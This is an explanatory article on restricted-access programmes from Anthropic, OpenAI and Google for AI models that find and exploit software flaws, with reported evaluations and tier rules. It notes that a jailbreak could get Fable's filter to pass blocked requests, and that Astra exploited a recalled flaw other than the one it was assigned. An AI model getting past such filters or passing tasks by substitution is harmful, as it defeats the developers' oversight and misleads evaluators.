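# Restricted Access to AI Systems That Find Software Vulnerabilities

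## How AI systems came to find and exploit software flaws

Some AI systems can search a program's code, find flaws that nobody had noticed, and write working attacks on them. Since 2026 the companies that build the strongest of these systems have released them first, or only, to users they have approved for defensive work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, does it through Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Both companies want defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers get tools of similar strength.

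A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are separate skills, and Anthropic's models became good at finding vulnerabilities first. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) recall that in March 2026 the company still rated Claude Opus 4.6 far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could do both, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

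### One flaw, from the code to the installed fix

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets a machine receiving data over the internet report exactly which pieces arrived, so that the sender repeats only the lost ones. The code that tracks the gaps mistakenly checked only one end of each reported range. This was harmless by itself, but it allowed a situation that ordinary traffic never produces, and nearby code handled that situation incorrectly. Anyone who knew of both errors could remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that answered a connection.

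Nobody reported the flaw for 27 years. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day, meaning that no fix exists because the software's maintainers do not yet know of it. In the weeks before the April announcement, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times. The runs together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but the team cautions that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. The cost of the whole search is a better guide to what a defender or an attacker would have to spend.

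Language models can produce plausible reports of flaws that do not exist, so a finding has little value until someone has an input that makes the program misbehave. For the OpenBSD flaw, that input is already most of the exploit, because the crash is the harm. Usually an exploit takes more work. In the same campaign, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. It also causes a crash, but the team thought it would be hard to turn that crash into a working attack. Developing an exploit from a proven flaw has traditionally taken skilled people a long time. Professional testers told the team that some exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

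Next, someone has to tell the maintainer, the person or group responsible for the software. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the vulnerability privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic set its deadline at 90 days plus another 45. Before contacting a maintainer, it has professional reviewers check the most serious findings by hand, so that maintainers are not overwhelmed by unverified reports. Disclosed vulnerabilities receive a number in a public catalogue, and "CVE" can mean either the number or the catalogue entry.

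This practice made Anthropic's claims hard to check at first. Over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues could describe only a handful. For some of the others, they published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document that will later let outsiders confirm that the company had the document in April. The hash does not show whether the finding is any good.

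The maintainer responds with a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the OpenBSD flaw has now been patched. But a patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can compare the code before and after the change to see where the weakness was. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large part of real-world harm to flaws that are public and patched but still open on machines that nobody has updated. When they tested Mythos Preview on 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers), the model picked 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. An OpenBSD machine that still lacks the patch is therefore probably in more danger now than it was before the announcement.

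### How a model searches code

To produce these findings, Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, formed a hypothesis about where it might fail, and ran the program to check. If the hypothesis was wrong, it tried another. Each run ended with either a statement that there was no bug or a report that included a proof and the steps to reproduce the bug.

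Most of the remaining design was meant to avoid waste. A thousand copies of a model with the same instructions would find the same flaw repeatedly, so each copy started from a different file. Before the search, the model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain anything interesting. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles raw data from the internet gets a 5. At the end, another copy read each report and filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

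Fuzzing, the most successful of the older automated tools, feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes, without any understanding of what the code is for. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. A model that reads the code can instead work out which unusual input would break an assumption, and then construct that input.

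The search is reliable only where the final test is reliable. Very good tests exist for errors in how a program handles memory. Software called a sanitizer stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not. When Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, every one turned out to be real. Sanitizers do not catch errors of logic, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, because the program still runs normally. Carlini and colleagues also report many logic errors, but acknowledge that they cannot check them with the same near-certainty.

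Attackers and defenders can both use this procedure, which is why security people call the capability dual-use. Defenders also have reason to write exploits, because an exploit shows how serious a flaw is. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. From the source code, it looked as if standard protections would block any attack, and only the working exploit revealed that they did not apply there. The team adds that Anthropic never explicitly trained the model for these skills, which came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same gains made the model better at writing patches.

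Researchers have begun to test AI systems on the discovery, proof and repair of vulnerabilities together. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) does this with 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. Attackers need discovery and proof as much as defenders do, so a developer that wants to sell repair cannot easily remove those two abilities from its system.

### The measurements behind the decision to restrict

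One of the benchmarks Anthropic cited in April was CyberGym, the predecessor of that test. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The AI system receives a text description of each flaw and the code from before the patch, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The scoring is strict in principle, because the input must crash the old version but not the patched one, which indicates that it hit the flaw in question rather than another. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. In 2025 the best combination of model and software completed about 20% of the tasks.

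A table in *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, gives CyberGym scores for two 2026 models, 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. That is a large rise in a year, but the gap between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, puts Opus 4.6 at about 74% after a later correction, which cuts Mythos Preview's lead from sixteen points to nine. Epoch AI also considers the benchmark close to its ceiling. Some descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and frontier models cause a crash more than 95% of the time when any flaw counts. CyberGym also covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, and it starts from flaws that someone has already found.

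The improvement was clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Anthropic had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to turn vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages, into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They report a similar jump on an internal test of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, with results graded on five levels from a simple crash to full control of the program's execution. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten separate targets, all of them fully patched. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview for exploits in the evening and had complete ones by morning.

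Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name this ability as one of Anthropic's primary reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. They were most concerned that the model could both build the separate parts of an attack and join them into a complete chain.

Epoch AI's analysis broadly supports that emphasis. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI was much less sure about discovery, because earlier models were already good at finding flaws and more spending on the search could account for much of the rise in findings. It cites curl, a heavily audited library that several AI tools had already scanned, where Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four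 false alarms. The library's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model worked at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. Its advantage in discovery may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, which would still save reviewers a good deal of time.

### Simulated networks and real ones

Exploiting a program is one part of a cyberattack. An intruder in a company's network also has to explore it, steal credentials and move from machine to machine over hours or days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulation of such an attack called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

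AISI published its first results in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level puzzles like those in hacking competitions, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It failed on another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial plant.

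A month later AISI had access to a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, some of the difference between the two models could be luck. The success on "Cooling Tower" is harder to attribute to luck, since no model had completed it before. The results also mean that a model's capability can rise noticeably between public releases, under the same name.

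AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend. The estimate for the newest models is uncertain because the test suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and these models complete nearly all of them. AISI does not claim to know whether a faster trend has begun.

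It is unclear how far these results carry over to a real company or ministry, because the simulated networks are small and have no defensive software or staff watching for intruders. The model also starts with access to the network and is not penalized for setting off alarms. On a defended network, a mistake that set off an alarm at the fifth step could end the attack, so an average of 22 steps without opposition gives little idea of how far the model would get against defenders. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it has access, and that these tests do not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

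Anthropic has reported some evidence that layered defences still hold. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them remotely. It did exploit kernel flaws in nearly a dozen cases where the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine.

### The test on classified US systems

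At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and that this took hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

Later that month, an anonymous US official gave a more modest account in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run a joint test through Project Glasswing. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, the official said, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) reported that the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment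 and that the White House and the Department of Defense did not immediately respond to questions.

By then *The Economist* had quoted the senator's sentence, and social media users had taken it to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces the confusion. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to read the line literally. He assumed the result depended on using Mythos alongside other tools, under very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out the caveats.

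The official's version seems safer to rely on, mainly because it claims less. The official is anonymous, but Warner was repeating what someone else had told him and was arguing for mandatory testing of new models at the time. Neither account gives the number of systems, the access the testers started with, or whether anyone was defending the networks. Without those facts, the episode cannot fill the gap that AISI's simulations leave.

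### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's evidence from September goes further on one point, since its testers used real, protected software. The company grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules that ties stronger capabilities to stricter safeguards. A model reaches the top cybersecurity grade, "Critical", if, without human intervention, it can find and write working zero-day exploits of every severity in many real-world critical systems that are hardened, meaning they have extra protections against attack. It also reaches that grade if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

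Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" this level for an upcoming model and slowed the model's development. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at that level.

Some of the supporting numbers are weak evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into exploits. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that some of these flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ends. Astra did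 far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Two long laboratory trials provide stronger evidence. OpenAI gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, along with their source code and standard research tools, and asked it to compromise each. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then noticed that the test copy lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to that release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control in less than 12 hours.

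An outside firm, Irregular, found a similar improvement. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These findings are compatible if "hardened" covers a range of protection, but the rating still depends partly on OpenAI's judgement. The threshold refers to many critical systems, while the system card describes only two in any detail. It withholds the product names, reasonably, because some users may not have installed a fix. None of these trials included a security team trying to stop the attack. They do establish that the model can get through production defences in at least some important software without expert help.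 The benchmark results in *Path to Astra* are for the model with the permissions that OpenAI gives approved defenders under Daybreak Blue, which differ from the default configuration.

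## The forms that restricted access takes

A restricted-access programme lets only approved users use an AI system, or its full cyber capabilities. For example, OpenAI uses account permissions to control what GPT-6 Astra will do for each customer, and Anthropic now does the same with its strongest models. This is possible because customers don't have a copy of the model. They send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, so the developer can refuse an account's requests or give it more cautious answers than another account gets.

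Developers restrict access in four ways. In a partner consortium, the developer picks the member organisations. Under tiered access, users apply, and those who give stronger proof of their identity and purpose get access to stronger capabilities. A developer can sell a model to everyone while blocking its cyber capabilities. In a staged release, chosen partners get the model first and the developer plans to widen access later. In practice, programmes combine these forms. OpenAI releases new models in stages within its top tier, and in October Anthropic made its consortium part of a tiered system.

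### What an approval changes

Approval can give a customer access to a model they could not use before, or loosen the safeguards on a model they already use. These safeguards consist of refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can switch off the classifiers for one account without changing the model.

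OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test that separates the effect of outer screening from that of the model's own refusals. The company collected requests for exploit chains, login bypasses and similar advanced work, and counted how many each model completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5% under the ordinary safeguards. OpenAI removes the outer screening for approved defenders in a tier called Daybreak Blue, but the rate there rose only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further, partly to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI offers it only in the higher tier, Daybreak Red. It was the only model to fulfill a sample request for a tool that gets past the prompts of Apple's password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies.

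The 2.0% figure probably understates how useful Blue is to most defenders, because OpenAI built the test around its most sensitive requests and left out everyday work such as incident response. The test also measures only whether a model responds, not whether the response works.

The two models differ much less in skill, so much of what a customer gains from the higher tier is permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark and at judging the severity of new ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, and it did best on ExploitBench at the standard length. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that the cyber model beat OpenAI's others at every task, which OpenAI's own results contradict.

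### Project Glasswing, a consortium of chosen partners

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could scan their own systems and open-source ones. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

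Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for running the model. The full amount would pay for about 5,000 searches as large as the one on OpenBSD. Once the credits run out, members pay $25 per million tokens they send and $125 per million they receive. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which work on open-source security, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

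The programme had no general application form. Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source, but other organisations had to lobby for the company's attention and spent two months doing so, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Members reach the model through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and do penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Members agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

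On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries that were poorly represented in the first group. Many of the new partners are vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet security requirements before they could use the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

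That brought the total to about 200. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A company that picks its members one at a time cannot come close to that number, and Anthropic began to offer other ways to get access.

Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 on 9 June, supplying it through Glasswing as an upgrade, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A US export-control directive interrupted access that month, and Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations. SecurityWeek reported that the company was still adding members to the Glasswing consortium in August. Anthropic also let business customers use Mythos 5 without joining the consortium, through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's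 own code and suggests patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced this option along with $35 million in credits for open-source security work.

On 6 October Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into the highest tier of its Cyber Verification Program. They keep their existing access and terms, and need no new approval for current models. Neither the April announcement nor the June one explains how a member could lose its place.

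### OpenAI's tiers, from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began with applications and identity checks. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, two months before Glasswing, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why the company checks users as well as requests. Someone preparing a patch and someone preparing an attack could both write "Find vulnerabilities in my code", and a filter cannot distinguish them from that sentence alone. OpenAI therefore kept its filters for the public and made access easier for verified users. Teams that wanted still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI continued to prohibit everyone from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised testing.

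OpenAI planned several levels of access from the start. In April it said that these would depend on trust, the needs of the user's work and its defensive value. They range from ordinary users tidying up their own code to organisations that protect many others. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named seventeen participants that month. Eight were banks or asset managers, and five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners of Glasswing. Although applications were open, the list of prominent users was not yet very different from Glasswing's. The first recipients of $10 million in credits did include smaller security firms, such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits. OpenAI also gave its specialised model at the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,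 to test its capabilities and safeguards.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the ladder into two Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red. Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI verifies who they are, checks the security of the account, restricts it to approved uses and requires signed legal statements about the applicant's work. Since 1 September individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that confirms their identity when they log in. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue, which covers finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Red is for teams that develop exploits or do red teaming, which simulates a real adversary's attack on an organisation. It requires separate approval (OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*), after which OpenAI enables the model for the account.

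In daily use, the customer decides which systems and actions are in scope. OpenAI advises running the model in an isolated environment, away from live systems and the open internet, and encourages customers to turn on a mode in which software reviews any action that needs extra permissions before the model carries it out. CyberScoop reported in August that organisations in Red work under close monitoring and supervision. These controls matter because the text of a legitimate request and a criminal one may be identical. A tool that reads someone's saved cookies, for example, is legitimate in a test that the owner has approved and criminal elsewhere. OpenAI's August announcement describes no procedure for withdrawing access.

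Many organisations will encounter these models only through a supplier. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) introduced an expanded partner programme with consultancies such as Accenture, IBM and PwC and security companies such as Sophos, Fortinet and Cloudflare. Partners can build the models into products or use them in services for clients. Access stays with the partner. In a managed service, OpenAI expects the partner's trained staff to operate the model and the client to receive the results. The number of approved users is therefore a poor guide to how many organisations benefit or how many systems the models are used on.

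GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for authorised vulnerability research, followed on 5 November. Like Astra, it is rated "Critical". OpenAI first released it to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to give the remaining approved Red customers access over the following weeks. Early users included security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. Automated requests must by default come from networks that OpenAI has approved, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, so a stolen access key would not normally be enough to use the model. OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has authority to do, and limits requests that could severely harm essential services.

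The Vanguard USA, which summarises CyberScoop's and TechCrunch's reports of the launch, also reports stricter identity and account requirements and gives OpenAI's figure of "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak. That figure covers the whole programme, and most of those people may never have used the Red models. On the day of the launch, OpenAI also opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, released nearly three months earlier, to every approved Red customer, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, which cites Channel NewsAsia. Approval for a tier therefore does not guarantee access to its newest model. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services that have little money.

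### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic announced its own application route, the Cyber Verification Program, in a footnote to the Glasswing launch announcement. The company planned to add new cyber safeguards to its general models, and security professionals could apply for an exemption if the safeguards interfered with their work. The first version of the program was free (Anthropic), covered the Opus and Sonnet models, and had a single level of access.

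*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an Anthropic email dated 2 September and published by a recipient, describes an exemption for one numbered account. Anthropic stopped blocking basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but only for the uses the applicant had described. It still blocked ransomware, large-scale data theft and command-and-control infrastructure (the servers attackers use to control machines they have taken over). Anthropic could narrow or revoke the exemption if activity went beyond the approved uses. Users could ask for a review of a mistaken block.

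The programme that replaced it on 6 October has three tiers. The version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* in force in early December sets them out as follows.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it allows | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | No default limit | Two days |
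| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its administrators applies on behalf of everyone. All applicants describe their security work.

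For Red Team Access, Anthropic also requires evidence of offensive work. An established testing firm needs one item from a short list, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for a CVE. A smaller firm without any of these must show at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. A CVE credit may be becoming weaker proof of skill, since AI systems have made it much easier to find a flaw that earns one.

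Security requirements rise with the tier. Defense Access requires a second login factor and access keys that the customer replaces every seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer allow such keys. Red Team Access adds staff background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic asks applicants to attest to these controls and can enforce only some of them technically. On its developer platform, for instance, a customer's workspace stays inactive until its key settings comply. Under the published procedure, Anthropic relies on the organisation's attestation for background checks.

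Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access in depth, in collaboration with the US government. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists general reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that access while the review continues, and unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

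On most business plans, an administrator must still assign the access to a workspace or role after approval and add the right people. In the upper tiers, these people must belong to the team named in the application. Organisations on the developer platform that exceed their limit lose the access in all their workspaces until they are back within it. Every tier forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), damage in the physical world, extortion and election interference. The bans that apply to every tier no longer name command-and-control servers, perhaps because red teams use them too, but Anthropic's general usage policy still applies in full.

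Approval covers the customer's own code and systems. A security firm needs a second approval for each service it sells, and its clients may see finished results but may not prompt the model. Anthropic has also begun to accept defensive products built on the model, if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic may remove customers who serve clients without approval. It may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

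Every tier includes the Mythos models. A lone researcher on an ordinary paid plan can now apply for a kind of model that Anthropic gave to about 50 organisations in April. The researcher would face more safeguards than a red team does, and Mythos use is billed separately on the cheapest plan. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview.

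A model's name has also become a poor guide to what a user can do with it. In results that accompany Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on two cybersecurity benchmarks, including 67.6% to 61.7% on CyScenarioBench. These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that lifting a general model's safeguards can matter as much as granting access to a reserved model.

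### Fable, the public version of Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Both use the same underlying model, but with different safeguards. When the safeguards classify a Fable 5 user's request as risky, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 users face fewer of these restrictions.

Fable customers therefore don't have to apply for cyber access. Anyone who can open an account can start, and software decides whether to allow each request. Anthropic expects users of its general models to be able to do secure code review, patch known problems and find vulnerabilities in their own source code. Analyzing malware or checking whether an exploit works may trigger a block, and people who do that work regularly need the Cyber Verification Program.

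The switch to Opus 4.8 also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to replicate AI models, and it happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. That average includes people who use Fable 5 to write emails or web pages, so it does not show how often the switch happens to security specialists. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might also go to the weaker model.

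The timing of Fable 5's release looks odd, because only a week earlier, on 2 June, Anthropic had written that general access to Mythos-level capabilities would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also noted how quickly the company had moved from giving a handful of organisations access to releasing a public version. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic settled for less precise safeguards. It had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and a filter can be strong but imprecise if it diverts a good deal of honest work.

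Blocking has little visible effect outside the sensitive fields. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. Anthropic gives only the Mythos score for its two cybersecurity benchmarks, so the results do not show how much cyber capability the public version retains.

This form reaches far more people than any programme that requires an application, and it relies the most on safeguards. A criminal who wants to use Mythos has to deceive the reviewers or steal an approved account. With Fable, the same criminal can buy access to the underlying model and only has to defeat the filter. An input that gets past the filter, known as a jailbreak, would be very valuable, and Anthropic would have to detect its use among ordinary traffic.

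### Google's staged releases

On 21 July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it made by tuning a fast, cheap general model to find and patch vulnerabilities. Governments and trusted partners would get it first, through a limited pilot that Google intends to expand over time. The stated purpose is to give frontline defenders a head start. Google was already using the model on its own code, including Chrome, Android and YouTube.

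The partners can use Google's model only through CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws, much as Anthropic's business customers use Mythos through Claude Security. A dishonest partner probably has less opportunity to misuse a tool built around repair than a model that accepts any instruction, although how much less depends on what the tool lets users ask for.

Google published no selection criteria, price or general release date for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. In a separate preview, selected companies could try CodeMender with Google's ordinary models, but only for testing. Google has since added the Fairwind Program, which offers advanced Gemini models to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, according to its *Proactive cyber defense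 for governments and enterprises*. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model it announced on 30 September.

A staged release differs from a consortium mainly in what the developer intends. Google presents its small first group as the start of a wider release, whereas Anthropic had no plan to widen access to Mythos Preview. If the developer gives no date or condition for the next stage, organisations outside the group cannot in practice tell a staged release from a consortium. They can plan more easily around GPT-6 Cyber, because OpenAI has said which customers will get access next and roughly when.

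### The four forms compared

| Form | Number of users | Strength of checks | Capability unlocked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner consortium (Project Glasswing) | About 50 organisations in April, about 200 after June | High: the developer chooses each member and sets security requirements | The developer's strongest model, with fewer safeguards than the public version | Most defenders are left out and have no general way to apply |
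| Tiered access (Daybreak, Cyber Verification Program) | "Thousands" of professionals in Daybreak; no published total for Anthropic's programme | From an identity check to proof of past work and, at Anthropic's top tier, a review with the US government | From fewer blocks on defensive work to help with developing exploits | The developer depends heavily on the user's word that the owner of a target has agreed to a test |
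| Public model with blocks (Fable) | Anyone who can open an account | No check of the user's security work; software screens each request | Code review and patching, with riskier requests going to a weaker model | One good jailbreak could open the full model to strangers, and the filter also stops honest work |
| Staged release (Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber) | Not published | Google selects the partners by criteria it has not published | A specialised model inside a repair tool | Outsiders do not know when, or on what terms, their turn will come |

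## The argument that defenders need a head start

The programmes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rest on the same reasoning. AI systems that find and exploit flaws will spread, and they will do less damage if defenders use them first. The time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' use of a comparable one is the head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, give it as Anthropic's reason for releasing Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing. The full argument has four premises:

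1. The capability would do serious harm if everyone had it.
2. Attackers will get a comparable capability later, but do not have it yet.
3. Defenders can use the interval to remove many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise find.
4. The restriction holds in the meantime.

The fourth premise depends on security at the developers and their partners, and it can fail even if the other three hold. The first three are matters of degree. A restriction might give defenders two months or twelve, and they might use that time to remove half of the flaws or hardly any.

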